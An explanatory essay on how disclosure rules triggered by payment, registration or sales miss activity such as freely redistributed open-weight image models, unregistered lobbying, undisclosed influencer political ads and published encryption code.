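# AI rules tied to commercial deployment and the open release of models they miss

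## What does it mean for a rule to depend on commercial or registered activity?

Many laws on artificial intelligence (AI) place duties on whoever offers a model or a service on a market. That party may have to document the model, label the pictures or text it generates, or report to a regulator. But a model is also a file that people copy, alter and give away, often with no seller who could be given these duties. Older rules had the same problem. Lawmakers designed lobbying registers and advertising labels to show the public who was behind an activity, but many of these rules applied only where somebody had been paid or had registered.

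Black Forest Labs sells online access to its FLUX models, which turn written descriptions into pictures. Customers open an account, buy credits and receive an access key. The company's June 2026 price list, *Welcome to the forest*, gives a starting price of $0.03 per megapixel for FLUX.2 pro. The seller is a named company with income and customer accounts.

In 2025 Civitai, a site where hobbyists share image models, banned models that imitate real people. Users saved the models before they disappeared and put over 5,000 of them on Hugging Face, the largest public repository of AI models, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. The models' new pages had names such as "LORA" or "Test model", and a visitor needed a separate website to find out whose face a model reproduced. Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025) found in *Deepfakes on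 Demand* that people build many such models from Black Forest Labs' FLUX models. A regulator looking for the responsible party might find only an account name.

### Triggers, and why lawmakers choose them

A disclosure regime is a set of rules that requires people to report or label an activity so that others can see who is behind it. The trigger is the fact that brings a person under those rules, such as taking a fee to lobby or selling a product. The term is already used in AI policy. For example, the Institute for Law & AI's *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* describes the amount of computation used to train a model as a possible "regulatory trigger".

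Payment is an attractive trigger for a rule because it leaves records with at least two parties, and because a person who is paid to speak may be speaking for someone else. It also involves intermediaries that can put pressure on a site themselves. Civitai attributed its ban on content depicting real people partly to new AI rules in the United States and Europe, but 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow* also describes growing pressure from the companies that process its payments. A site that took no money would probably have been harder to pressure.

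Registration gives the state a name and an address, so a court knows whom to summon. A rule triggered by registration works only when people have a reason to register, such as needing a licence to trade. Anyone who can do the same thing without registering never appears on the list. A sale sets a definite point before which an inspector can examine the product, and the seller can recover the cost of the inspection through the price.

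A size threshold deliberately excludes small operators. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) calls thresholds a standard way of setting a rule's scope and gives the example of US businesses with under $500,000 in annual revenue, which are exempt from certain federal record-keeping duties. AI thresholds usually measure the computation used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps. The EU AI Act sets a threshold at 10^25 FLOP, and a US executive order of 2023, since rescinded, set one at 10^26. *Regulating the AI Frontier*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says that computation is fairly easy to define, measure and verify, and that a threshold based on it automatically excludes small developers because the most compute-intensive models cost tens or hundreds of millions of dollars to train. *Entity-Based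 Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes attaching duties to the large developer as a company instead of to particular models.

*Beyond Training* (2026) compared the existing computation thresholds and found that every regime counts training, which happens at the developer's end. It found none that attaches a duty to inference, the running of a finished model, which is all that a person with a downloaded copy needs to do.

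Lawmakers also have a reason not to regulate private speech and hobbies. For example, noema-art's *dutchbaroqueflux-klein* is a modified FLUX model that generates images in the style of seventeenth-century Dutch painting. Its maker trained it on 21 captioned pictures and published the pictures and settings with it. Filing a form about a model like this might take longer than making it did, and the public would probably learn little from the filing.

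### From a developer's server to a stranger's computer

Weights are the numbers, learned in training, that determine how a model behaves. A closed model's weights stay on the servers of the developer or a partner, and users send requests that the operator can refuse or filter. An open-weight model has weights that anyone can download. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel point out in *Beyond the Binary* (2025) that such a model is not fully open source, since developers often withhold the training data or parts of the code. For example, FLUX.2 dev has downloadable weights, but the European Open Source AI Index reports in its *FLUX* entry that it found no list of the model's data sources.

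FLUX.2 klein, a smaller model in the same family, has spread more widely. Black Forest Labs released it in two sizes, with 4 billion and 9 billion parameters (4B and 9B). The company sells pictures made with the model from about one and a half cents each and also offers the weights for download. According to Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.2 [klein]*, the release announcement, the 4B model needs about 13 gigabytes of graphics memory, which a good gaming computer has. The company also published "base" versions for people who want to modify the model.

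The weights are on Hugging Face, a hosting platform where anyone can download models that others have made. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, counted 1.86 million models there. Some people fine-tune the models they download, training them further on new data. On July 1, 2026, a developer with the account name wikeeyang released Flux2-Klein-9B-True-V2, a version of the 9B model that has had a second round of fine-tuning and makes pictures that look more like photographs. ComfyUI Wiki's *Flux2-Klein-9B-True-V2* (2026) reports over 187,000 downloads.

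That was a full fine-tune, which adjusts the model's own weights. Hobbyists more often use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which takes less computing power because it leaves the original weights frozen and trains a small add-on file. According to guides that Hawkins and colleagues found, 20 images of a person, a graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory and about 15 minutes are enough to make one.

wikeeyang's model comes in nine files. Eight of them store the weights less precisely, a step called quantisation, so that the model takes up less memory. A stranger picks the file that suits the machine at home, and from then on can make pictures with the internet cable unplugged. Black Forest Labs sees neither the requests nor the results. By the definition in *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), both the fine-tune and its quantised copies are derived models, because they inherit another model's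 weights before some further change.

Redistribution means that someone other than the developer makes a copy available, changed or unchanged. It can be lawful. The 4B model carries the Apache 2.0 licence, a standard software licence that permits copying and commercial use, and its description, Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.2 [klein] 4B*, also appears on another account that hosts a copy. Descendants can span several generations. Laufer and colleagues traced 146 descendants of one IBM language model, Granite 3.1. They also found that licences tend to become more permissive in later generations, sometimes departing from the original developer's terms. The developer cannot recall any of these copies. Özcan and colleagues write that open weights come with "no undo button", because deleting the first file does not remove the others.

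### Four ways to lie outside a rule's effect

The claim that such a copy has escaped regulation can mean four different things. The best-documented examples come from the rules of hosting platforms, which are private policies but have the same parts as laws: a trigger, a duty, and someone who may or may not enforce it.

The rule may never have covered the activity. A law on sellers, for example, has never applied to people who give fine-tunes away. Evidence for this comes from the rule's wording and from dates. Hawkins and colleagues found that the first model with Civitai's "Celebrity" tag appeared in November 2022, the month the site opened and almost two years before the EU AI Act came into force, so whoever posted it was not evading a duty under that Act.

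Avoidance means lawfully arranging an activity so that it does not meet the trigger. Before its 2025 ban, Civitai prohibited suggestive portrayals of real people, but the policy applied to the pictures on display, so an uploader who kept the sample images clean complied with its wording, whatever the model could produce. Hawkins and colleagues found 34,439 models with the "Celebrity" tag. Only 46 also carried the tag "nsfw" (not safe for work), but almost 5,000 carried "sexy", and one description of a model of an adult performer mentioned training on "nsfw" images. This suggests avoidance but shows little about any one uploader, since an innocent person would also post clean samples. Better evidence would be an activity that changed form but not substance just after a rule appeared, or a cluster of cases just under a size threshold.

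Non-compliance means meeting a rule's trigger but ignoring its duty. It looks simpler to prove, since it requires only a covered person, a clear duty and a failure to perform it, but the duty can be unclear. Hugging Face's policy, as Hawkins and colleagues quote it, prohibits content published without the explicit consent of the people it represents, and they found almost 200 models of identifiable people on the site with no mention of consent. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025) also treats the 5,000 re-uploads from Civitai as violations. 404 Media found nothing in the policy that explicitly forbids models of real people. If that reading is right, many of the uploads broke no site rule, despite their ugly purpose.

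Displacement is the movement of an activity from a covered channel to an uncovered one because of the rule. It is the hardest of the four to establish because it requires showing that the rule caused the move. Wang, Xu and Lin (2026), in *Monet*, collected 23,947 image models whose makers advertised them for purposes that the big platforms restrict, mostly sexual ones. On April 23, 2025, Civitai tightened its content rules, and the next day a large batch of such models from Civitai appeared on CivArchive, an archive with no published content policy. Despite the close timing, this looks more like an effort to preserve existing files than like makers taking their work elsewhere. New uploads of this kind to Civitai barely fell, from 451 in April to 446 in May, and CivArchive routinely collects models from other sites.

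*It Takes a Forum* (2026) quotes a post on 4chan, an anonymous message board: "Since Civitai banned celebrity LoRAs, we had to make private new ones". The ban caused the displacement, at least for the people the writer had in mind. In another case from the study, pressure on one channel reduced activity. Posts promoting an image application fell sharply after it withdrew its reward credits, though some users moved to alternatives.

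*From Celebrities to Anyone* (2026) found that 63% of the models 4chan users shared through one archive had disappeared from their original site at least once and were still available. The survival of these copies is weaker evidence than it may seem, because platforms themselves had mirrored about 41% of the models that Wang and colleagues collected. A second copy may well have existed before anyone deleted the first.

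Timing can also be misleading evidence of displacement. Uploads of celebrity models to Civitai jumped in August 2024, the month the EU AI Act came into force, but Hawkins and colleagues point to a much more likely cause, the release of Black Forest Labs' first FLUX model that same month. Convincing evidence of displacement would show activity falling in the channel the rule covers and rising by a similar amount in the one it doesn't, with no such shift in comparable activity unaffected by the rule.

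Publishing weights openly is not evasion by any of these standards. Stability AI released Stable Diffusion, the model that started much of this activity, in 2022, before the AI Act became law. Developers have ordinary reasons to publish, such as research, outside improvements and customers who want to run a model on their own machines. Black Forest Labs also puts its name and a licence on what it releases, so it is no harder to find than when it sells access. Calling an open release avoidance would require some sign that the developer chose it to avoid a particular duty.

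### Free releases can still be commercial

A firm can give a product away as part of its business. Black Forest Labs does so with FLUX.2 klein, and the terms of a later model, FLUX 3 Image Klein, show how a free release can be tied to paid sales. According to Releasebot's *Black Forest Labs Release Notes*, which reprints the company's announcements, individuals and firms with annual revenue under $5 million may use the weights commercially for free, while larger organisations need a separate licence or the company's paid service. Meta set a much higher threshold. *Open-Access AI* (Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma, 2024) notes that the licence of Llama 3.2, a free language model, excluded companies with more than 700 million monthly users unless Meta agreed. The EU AI Act accounts for such cases because its definition of placing on the market includes free supply in the course of a commercial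 activity.

A "non-commercial" licence can limit what the recipient may do with a model without settling whether the company is acting commercially when it provides the model. For example, Black Forest Labs' *FLUX Non-Commercial License v2.1* offers weights for the recipient's "non-commercial and non-production use".

A payment can also involve very little commerce. Civitai's users can tip one another in credits, and Hawkins and colleagues put the tips for all the celebrity models at roughly $1,500, or about four cents a model. A rule triggered by any payment would cover some of those uploaders, but a rule limited to businesses might cover hardly any. The Dutch painting model, conversely, is free, yet its page advertises the service its maker used to train it. The fine-tune by wikeeyang is also free and carries the non-commercial licence. Whether its 187,000 downloads serve somebody's business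 depends on what wikeeyang does for a living, which a download page need not mention.

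## How did lobbying and paid promotion escape disclosure rules?

American lobbying law distinguishes people who lobby for a living from people who occasionally write to their senator, mainly by counting the hours they spend lobbying. An earlier law, from 1946, didn't count hours, and the Supreme Court applied it only to those whose "principal purpose" was to lobby members of Congress directly. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Lobbying Registration and Disclosure*, this left out many people and organisations that spent heavily on lobbying alongside other work. The Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995 replaced that law and set numerical thresholds.

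### The 20% test

The Secretary of the Senate and the Clerk of the House, who keep the lobbying register, explain the current test in their *Lobbying Disclosure Act Guidance* (2008, last revised in 2025). A person counts as a lobbyist for a client if the client pays for the work, the work includes more than one lobbying contact, and lobbying takes up at least 20% of the time the person spends on that client over any three-month period. A contact is a call, letter or meeting with a covered official on the client's behalf. Time spent on research and planning for a contact also counts towards the 20%.

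Suppose a consultant works 40 hours a week for one client for 13 weeks, or 520 hours, of which 20% is 104. The consultant can spend 103 hours, more than two and a half working weeks, preparing for and attending meetings with members of Congress without becoming a lobbyist under the Act. At 104 hours, the consultant becomes a lobbyist, and the firm has 45 days to register if it earns more than $3,500 a quarter from the client for lobbying.

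The percentage also depends on how much other work the client buys. A consultant who lobbies for 60 of the 250 hours spent on a client spends 24% of that time lobbying. If the client adds 60 hours of general business advice, the share falls to 19%, though the amount of lobbying is the same.

Dividing the work between two people can have the same effect. In one official example, a lawyer meets officials but spends only 15% of her time for the client on lobbying. Her colleague spends 25% of his on lobbying but never contacts an official. Neither counts as a lobbyist, so the firm doesn't have to register for that client, however much it earns from their lobbying. A firm that lobbies for a client free of charge doesn't have to register either, because it has no income from the client to count toward the $3,500 threshold.

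Hardly anyone checks how many hours lobbyists spend lobbying. Auble, who studied lobbying registrations for the Center for Responsive Politics, a group that tracks money in US politics, said the threshold rests "largely on the honor system" (*Lobbying Moves into the Shadows*, 2013). Lobbyists on a fixed retainer may keep no hourly records and estimate the share of their time spent lobbying. The government's audit office examines a sample of lobbyists' reports, but its mandate does not require it to look for people who never filed. *Shadow Lobbyists* (d'Este, Draca and Fons-Rosen, 2023) found only one referral for illegal lobbying in the Act's history, in 2014.

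The best-known person to work near the 20% threshold was Tom Daschle, a former Democratic leader of the Senate, who joined the law firm Alston & Bird as a "policy advisor" in 2004. According to d'Este and colleagues, the firm's lobbying revenue rose from $2.6 million that year to $6.6 million the next. Daschle did not register as a lobbyist until 2016. He may have stayed below the threshold for every client until then, but no outsider has the timesheets needed to check. William Luneburg, a law professor who co-wrote the American Bar Association's lobbying manual, told Mother Jones for *Washington's Vanishing Lobbyists Hide Behind the Rules* that a person can do "a hell of a lot of lobbying" in 19% of their time.

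### How many lobbyists were missing from the register?

Timothy LaPira, a political scientist, estimated the number from a commercial directory, Lobbyists.info, rather than a list produced under the law. The directory had 31,967 entries in 2012. LaPira drew 367 of them at random and removed the federal employees and election professionals, which left 285 lobbyists. According to a set of slides also called *Shadow Lobbyists*, 34.0% of the 285 had not registered, 18.2% had registered but reported no lobbying that year, and 47.7% were registered and active.

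The sample is small, so each share could be off by five or six percentage points. But scaling it up to the whole directory gives an estimate of 11,850 active registered lobbyists, which is close to the 12,389 in the register.

What the other half were doing is less clear. A directory entry shows that someone works in the trade, but coverage under the Act depends on how many hours they spend on each client. Some of the unregistered people were probably never covered, some may have arranged their work to stay under 20%, and some may have broken the law. The slides don't distinguish between these groups. The registered but inactive people may have had no lobbying work in 2012. d'Este and colleagues also note that LaPira's related work with Herschel Thomas counted policy advocacy in general, including reports and public relations campaigns, which is probably broader than lobbying as the Act defines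 it.

LaPira also estimated spending on undisclosed lobbying. Registered lobbying cost $268,495 per active lobbyist in 2012. Multiplying this by the 12,982 people in the unregistered and inactive groups gives about $3.5 billion, slightly more than all the spending on the public record. The estimate is weak because it assigns the same spending to someone who may lobby for a few hours a week as to a full-time lobbyist.

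### What happened to revenue when former officials joined

d'Este and colleagues looked for traces of unregistered lobbying in the accounts of registered firms. Lobbying firms must report their revenue from each client. If a former congressional official joins a firm without registering and the firm's lobbying revenue then rises, the new arrival may have contributed to the lobbying.

They used a career database to find former members of Congress and former staff, leaving out the most junior, who had joined lobbying firms but never registered. Most of the usable evidence came from 129 large firms with an average of ten or more registered lobbyists. These firms employed 43 such people at some point between 1998 and 2012. The main model was:

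ln(R_jt) = α_j + δ_t + β·Shadow_jt + γ·Registered_jt + ε_jt

R_jt is the lobbying revenue of firm j in half-year t. Shadow_jt is the number of unregistered former officials at the firm, and Registered_jt is the number of registered lobbyists. α_j accounts for permanent differences between firms, δ_t accounts for anything that affects all firms in the same half-year, and ε_jt is the remaining error. β is approximately the proportional change in revenue when one more unregistered former official joins.

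The estimate for β was about 20%. Comparing each firm with itself a year earlier gave a smaller estimate, about 12%. The study's summary gives a range of 10–20%. The estimates for small and medium-sized firms were mostly negative and imprecise, so the result applies mainly to the largest firms.

A firm might also hire a former official because business is already growing. d'Este and colleagues tested for this with 26 cases in which a firm with no former officials hired one. Revenue was fairly flat over the two years before the hire, jumped when the person arrived and stayed higher. A sudden rise in demand would probably also have caused a burst of hiring of registered lobbyists at the same time, but in a revised version of the paper, they found none.

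Another possibility is that any extra employee frees registered lobbyists to bring in more money. To test this, the study used archived web pages to reconstruct the staff lists of the large firms and found 4,969 unregistered employees who had never worked in Congress. Random samples of these employees had no consistent effect on revenue. Most of the revenue increase came from new clients, which suggests that firms were not mainly using a famous name to charge existing clients more.

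That last finding could have an innocent explanation. A former senator can bring in clients and leave the calls to Congress to registered colleagues. Revenue would rise just as it does in the data, but winning a client is not a lobbying contact. D'Este and colleagues describe these people as "rainmakers" and stress that their results are not evidence of illegal activity.

They do think the effect is too large to fit easily with the 20% rule. In one version of the analysis, an unregistered former official added about as much revenue as a registered lobbyist of middling skill, supposedly while spending a fifth as many hours lobbying. But this comparison assumes that revenue comes from hours spent lobbying, which may not be true for someone who brings in clients. The margins of error for the two groups also overlap.

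D'Este and colleagues estimate that unregistered former officials contributed $149 million to the firms' revenue, most of it in the last five years of the period. They multiplied the estimated effect by each firm's average revenue and by the number of half-years in which it employed such a person, a calculation they call "back of the envelope". The total is 1.8% of the large firms' revenue, whereas the growth in registered former officials accounts for about 38%.

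LaPira's $3.5 billion was for a single year, while the $149 million is for fifteen. LaPira's figure assigns an average cost to everybody in a directory who was not on the active register. The $149 million, which measures the effect of 43 people at large firms, has better evidence behind it but leaves out companies' in-house staff, think tanks and consultancies that file nothing. Nobody has a good estimate of total undisclosed lobbying, partly because the test for who must register depends on hours that are private.

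### Fewer registered lobbyists after the 2007 reform

Congress tightened the rules in 2007, after the Jack Abramoff lobbying scandal. The Honest Leadership and Open Government Act required reports every quarter instead of every six months, added reports on political contributions, and made former members and staff wait one to two years before taking lobbying jobs. It also introduced criminal penalties. Sheila Krumholz, who ran the Center for Responsive Politics, suggested in Roll Call's *As Numbers Shrink, Lobbyists Seek More Rules* (2011) that these gave people who lobbied only a little a reason to stay off the register.

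The number of active registered lobbyists then fell by about a sixth, from 14,833 in 2007 to 12,359 in 2013, according to the Center for Responsive Politics' *Lobbying Database* (2014). Reported spending rose from $2.87 billion to $3.24 billion over the same years, roughly matching inflation, so fewer registered lobbyists accounted for about the same amount of spending in real terms.

The 2007 Act fits the timing of the decline in registered lobbyists much better than the explanation in early accounts, which blamed Barack Obama for restricting the hiring of recent lobbyists when he became president in January 2009. Huffington Post's *Obama's Anti-Lobbyist Policies Not Pushing Lobbying Underground After All* (2010) reports that 3,627 lobbyists deregistered in 2008, compared with 548 in 2007 and 1,467 in 2009. The Center for Responsive Politics and OMB Watch, another transparency group, had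 also blamed Obama's restrictions but withdrew that argument after looking at the dates. When the Sunlight Foundation's *Erring on the side of shady* (2014) asked people in the lobbying industry about the decline, they most often mentioned both the Act and Obama's order.

The Congressional Research Service found no comparable break in new registrations and terminations, which continued at about the same pace from 2001 to 2010. Both sets of figures can be right because they count different things. A firm files a separate registration for each client, so it can keep all its clients on the register while naming fewer of its staff as lobbyists.

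The Center for Responsive Politics followed lobbyists who had registered in 2011 and were inactive in 2012. Nearly half were still with the same employer, and many continued to influence policy, according to Roll Call's *Lobbying Without a Trace* (2013). This is decent evidence that lobbying continued off the register, though some of them had presumably moved to management or other work. The number of unregistered former officials at large lobbying firms was also trivial before 2005 and grew strongly from 2007. To check whether their database, whose owner was founded only in 2006, had missed earlier cases, d'Este and colleagues examined by hand the careers of about 300 people who left Congress between 2004 and 2007. They found very few such cases, all at very small firms.

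Palmer and Schneer (2019), cited by d'Este and colleagues, found that waiting periods also diverted former members of Congress from lobbying to seats on company boards. The rule changed the work these people did, though a board seat may be another way to sell influence.

### Paying the influencer instead of the platform

US federal rules on online political advertising depend on who receives the fee. The Federal Election Commission (FEC), which administers campaign finance law, first extended its advertising rules to the internet in 2006. It explained in *Internet Communications* (2006) that ordinary people had to pay large sums to reach an audience by television or radio but could speak online for little or nothing. It therefore covered only advertising that someone paid to place on another person's website, which left out citizens writing on their own blogs.

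The current version, in force since 2023, keeps this idea. The Federal Election Commission requires disclaimers on political messages "placed for a fee on another person's website, digital device, application, or advertising platform". If a campaign pays Facebook $2,000 to show a video asking for votes, the video must state who paid. If the campaign pays an influencer $2,000 to post the same video on their own account, the rule doesn't require a disclaimer, because the campaign paid for an endorsement and not for ad space.

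The Federal Election Commission left this gap deliberately. An earlier draft of its rules covered messages "placed or promoted for a fee". According to Political Law Briefing, the word "promoted" would have covered, for example, someone paid to republish a campaign's message and spread it more widely. The commissioners removed the word before the vote and asked for further public comment, as JD Supra's *New Internet Communications Rules* describes. Weber's *How to Close the Federal Election Commission's Dark Money Loophole* (2026) summarizes their reasoning that influencers are individuals expressing themselves, even when they are paid to do it.

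Two Democratic commissioners, Weintraub and Broussard, disagreed. They argued that influencers must tell their audience when a toothpaste company pays them, and should have to do the same when a candidate pays them. This argument is hard to rebut with the FEC's own 2006 reasoning, because the Commission wanted to protect people who speak online at their own expense, and an influencer with a contract and a script is in a different position. The better argument for caution is that a broad rule could also cover a volunteer who gets a free T-shirt or a train fare. Weber's proposal would count gifts and special access as payment.

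Campaigns used the gap heavily in the 2026 midterm elections. The New York Times searched spending reports for the names of people who had endorsed candidates, in an investigation carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer as *Political campaigns are quietly paying influencers to support candidates* (2026). Josh Greene, a left-wing influencer with nearly 800,000 followers, had received money from at least seven politicians or groups supporting them, and did not always tell viewers. Tom Steyer's campaign for governor of California paid 17 influencers at least $5,000 each. One of them, who had over 14 million TikTok followers, received $400,000.

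The reports are public, but a voter would have to suspect a particular video and then search for the payment behind it. Intermediaries make that search harder. Steyer's campaign hired one firm, which hired another, which paid Greene through an agency. The Times could trace the payment because California requires campaigns to report what their contractors pay to others. Federal campaigns don't have to do this. A group backing Senator Ed Markey of Massachusetts confirmed that it had paid Greene $3,500 through the same agency, but federal filings showed no payment to him for supporting Markey.

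Some organisers wanted the payment hidden. A marketing agency told a TikTok user in Michigan that her videos would carry no label and that the group funding them "will not be mentioned". She told the Times that the warnings put her off. Weber describes a Democratic-aligned programme called Chorus that offered influencers $8,000 a month under contracts that forbade them to reveal the arrangement.

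NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, tested how influencers would respond to such terms. In October 2026 it invented a consulting firm and offered 60 political influencers up to $2,000 for a one-minute TikTok video supporting a congressional candidate, on condition that they hid the payment. Twenty-one were interested and did not object to the condition, and five declined, according to Political Wire's *Political Influencers Caught in Sting* (2026). The headline figure of 35% in NewsGuard's *Pay to Say* (2026) is these 21 as a share of everyone approached. Nobody made a video, so the sting measured only willingness, and some of the 21 might have changed their minds on seeing a contract.

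Campaigns would hire influencers under any disclaimer rule, because influencers cost less than television and reach people who don't watch it, so not all of this hiring is evasion. The evidence doesn't show how much money moved to influencers because their posts carried no disclaimer. The contracts that forbid disclosure are stronger evidence of evasion, because a buyer who wanted only the audience wouldn't need that clause.

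Four states require influencers to disclose payment for political posts, but only in state and local races. California is one of them, but the Times found three undisclosed posts by influencers whom Katie Porter's campaign for governor had paid. Another seven posts disclosed the payment in a section of TikTok's comments that viewers had to click to open. One of the influencers said he and the campaign had put the disclosure there because TikTok, which bans paid political posts, would otherwise have removed the video.

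These California posts triggered the disclosure rule, so the undisclosed ones appear to have broken it. Enforcement has been mild so far. Linzer, Tzanis and Woolley (2026) report in *Mapping the Political Influencer Industry and the Problems it Causes for Democracy* that the state's regulator investigated undisclosed posts by influencers whom Steyer's campaign had paid and closed the case without fines. Austin (2026) reports in *California may fine content creators who don't disclose they were paid* that in August 2026 the state was considering whether to fine creators.

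### Consumer advertising: wide coverage, little disclosure

The toothpaste rule comes from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices consumer advertising but exempts political messages. Since 2015 the FTC has stated explicitly that anyone who receives something in return for posting about a brand must clearly disclose it, on their own account or anywhere else. In guidance from 2017 and 2019, it told influencers which words to use, such as "#ad", and in 2019 it also told them to put the words where people would see them. This is roughly the rule that Weber wants the FEC to copy.

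Very few people seem to follow the disclosure rule. *How Much Influencer Marketing Is Undisclosed?* (Ershov, He and Seiler, 2023) examined over 100 million posts from 2014 to 2021 that mentioned any of 268 brands with a large following on Twitter, now X, and estimated that 96% of the sponsored posts carried no disclosure.

Since hidden advertisements carry no label, Ershov and colleagues had to infer them from the wording of posts. Only 773,393 posts had a disclosure. These often contained phrases such as "use code" and "limited edition", while posts without a disclosure were more likely to contain "oh my god" or complaints about customer service. They assumed that hidden advertisements use the same vocabulary as open ones, because brands often dictate the wording and influencers have little fear of detection.

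The classifier also needed examples of ordinary posts, but some of the unlabeled posts were undisclosed advertisements. The researchers therefore selected about 3.8 million posts that contained at least one of the 20 most typical ordinary phrases and none of the 20 most typical commercial ones. They trained the classifier on a sample of these posts and on the disclosed advertisements, after deleting the selection phrases so that it had to learn from the remaining words. It classified about 90% of the posts held back for testing correctly.

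Even a good classifier can badly overcount advertisements when most posts are ordinary. Suppose it catches 89% of advertisements and wrongly flags 8% of ordinary posts, which is close to its performance in the test. If it flags 200 posts out of 1,000, about 68 are ordinary and it has missed about 16 advertisements, so the true number of advertisements is about 148. Ershov and colleagues used the known error rates to correct their count in this way.

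The study estimated that 19% of the unlabelled posts, about 19 million, were sponsored. The 773,393 labelled advertisements were therefore only about 4% of all sponsored posts.

The estimate's weakest part is its assumption about vocabulary. Typical phrases in the disclosed posts included "chance win" and "enter win", and because the classifier has no data on payments, a fan who copied a brand's competition message unpaid would look much like a paid promoter. But the error could be large without changing the conclusion. If only 5% of the unlabelled posts were advertisements, instead of 19%, about 87% of sponsored posts would still be undisclosed. Advertisements would have to make up less than 0.8% of the unlabelled posts for most sponsored posts to have been disclosed.

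The FTC's rule covers anyone a brand pays to post, and its guidance explains how to disclose the payment. A US influencer who leaves out the label is therefore already breaking a rule, so changing when the rule applies would not help. The FEC's rules do have a gap, because an influencer paid by a federal campaign can lawfully leave out the label.

Weak enforcement probably explains much of the failure to follow the FTC's rule. According to Ershov and colleagues, the FTC learns of hidden advertising mainly from consumer complaints, which tend to concern famous people, but undisclosed posts came disproportionately from smaller accounts. The FTC had never fined an influencer, and the only brand it had fined, the tea company Teami, paid $1 million, about the price of four celebrity posts. Platforms were not liable for hidden advertisements and made no systematic effort to find them.

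Firmer guidance and more warnings may have helped a little. The undisclosed share fell from 98.4% in 2014 to 94.4% in 2021, so the disclosed share more than tripled but remained tiny. If the FEC adopted the FTC's trigger without better means of detection, many political posts that now lawfully omit disclosure might continue to omit it illegally. The FEC would have an advantage, though, because campaign spending reports already name some of the people a campaign has paid, while the FTC has no such list.

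### Does restricted money always find another outlet?

In *The Hydraulics of Campaign Finance Reform* (1999), the legal scholars Samuel Issacharoff and Pamela Karlan made the classic argument that limiting political money in one place moves it to another. They compared it to water, which has to go somewhere. The Supreme Court had allowed Congress to limit what people give to candidates but not what they spend independently. Demand for influence and the cost of campaigning stayed high, so donors who reached the limit moved their money to political parties and to outside groups whose advertisements avoided asking directly for a vote. Issacharoff and Karlan thought this could leave politics worse off, because voters can punish a candidate but can do little to a group with a vague name.

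The argument needs adjusting for disclosure rules because, unlike a contribution limit, a label doesn't stop anyone from spending. It should therefore displace only those whom publicity would hurt, such as a campaign that wants an endorsement to look spontaneous or a former official who hopes to work in government again. A company that doesn't mind people knowing whom it has hired has little reason to avoid disclosure. This may be why so much lobbying money stayed on the public record after 2007 even as the number of lobbyists listed there fell.

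Critics object that the comparison with water assumes a fixed amount of money. Some donors give because a politician asks them to, and may be relieved when the law forbids the request. *The Election After Reform* (2006), a collection edited by the political scientist Michael Malbin, examined what happened after Congress banned unlimited gifts to the national parties in 2002. Unions and some very rich individuals got around the ban by giving large sums to independent groups in the 2004 election, but corporations, which had been major givers to the parties, mostly did not.

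The argument is also too easy to confirm after the fact, since spending has nearly always grown in some channel. A proper test would predict which channel will grow and how much of the lost money will turn up there. The lobbying evidence doesn't meet that standard. Nearly half of the lobbyists who went inactive in 2012 had stayed with their employers, which is a lot of continuity, but the rest had left.

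The EU's regulation on political advertising, which has applied in full since October 10, 2025, applies more broadly than the FEC's rules. It covers political messages that someone would normally pay for, whoever receives the money, as well as a campaign's own in-house work. Advertisements must carry a label and a notice identifying the sponsor and the amounts spent. Google and Meta, which held the best records of political advertising, stopped selling it in the EU rather than operate under these rules, which Meta called unworkable.

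Their withdrawal doesn't by itself show where campaigns went next. To test whether spending moved to other channels, researchers would need to compare spending on those channels with spending in countries where the two companies still sell political advertisements. Payments to influencers are an obvious place to look, but the regulation covers those too, so a campaign that hid them would be breaking the rules. The regulation does not cover opinions that people express in a personal capacity, so a supporter who makes a video without pay does not have to label it, even if it reaches more voters than the advertisement it replaced.

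## What happened when the regulated thing was a file that anyone could copy?

Once somebody has posted a file, strangers can copy it, use it and pass it on with no further work from its author. Lobbyists and influencers, by contrast, have to keep going to meetings or posting, so a better-drafted rule can still apply to them. US authorities faced the problem of copied files with encryption software in the 1990s, and later with gun designs and programs that hide where cryptocurrency came from.

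### Encryption: the licence that became an email

For most of the 1990s, people needed a government licence to send strong encryption software out of the United States. The State Department, which classed such software with weapons, issued the licences until late 1996, when the Commerce Department took over for most products. The requirement applied to exports whether or not money changed hands. Posting code online counted as an export because people abroad could download it. A version of that definition survives in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Export Administration Regulations* (2021), which treat putting encryption software on a website as an export unless the person takes precautions against unauthorised transfer.

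Unlike the lobbying and influencer rules, these covered people who gave their work away, but they did not restrict printed books. Supporters of PGP, a free program for encrypting email, therefore published its source code (the human-readable text of a program) as a book. Volunteers in Europe scanned the pages and rebuilt the program. The process was rather laborious, but it avoided the rules lawfully.

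Programmers abroad could also write their own encryption software. In 1999 a team under Lance Hoffman at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States, so foreign buyers had alternatives to American products. The count doesn't show that licensing pushed the work abroad, since much of the underlying mathematics had been published and foreign firms had their own customers.

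Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, challenged the rule in court. He wanted to publish an encryption program and a paper about it, and he sued in 1995 after the State Department told him he needed a licence. A federal district court agreed with him that source code is speech. In 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit appeals court held that the licensing scheme was a prior restraint, meaning that it let officials forbid speech before anyone had heard it. The court withdrew that opinion so that a larger panel could rehear the case. But the government changed the rules in January 2000 and the rehearing never happened, so the case produced no binding appellate ruling.

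Under the new rules, people could publish encryption source code without applying for a licence if they sent the government one email with the code's web address or a copy of it. According to the law firm Thompson Hine, code published online often stayed under export control, including licensing requirements, until its author sent that email.

The email requirement is the clearest precedent for a disclosure duty on free publication. It applied to students and companies alike, and complying took a few minutes. Sending the email also spared the author a licence application. A hobbyist would have much less reason to comply with a duty to notify that didn't replace a licence requirement. The government learned only where a program was, not who had downloaded it or why.

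In March 2021 the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, stopped requiring an email notice for most published encryption code. It expected the change to reduce the number of notices by 80%. The notice is still required for code that uses "non-standard cryptography", roughly methods that no standards body has approved. An author who has posted such code online must send another notice if the web address changes, but not if only the code changes.

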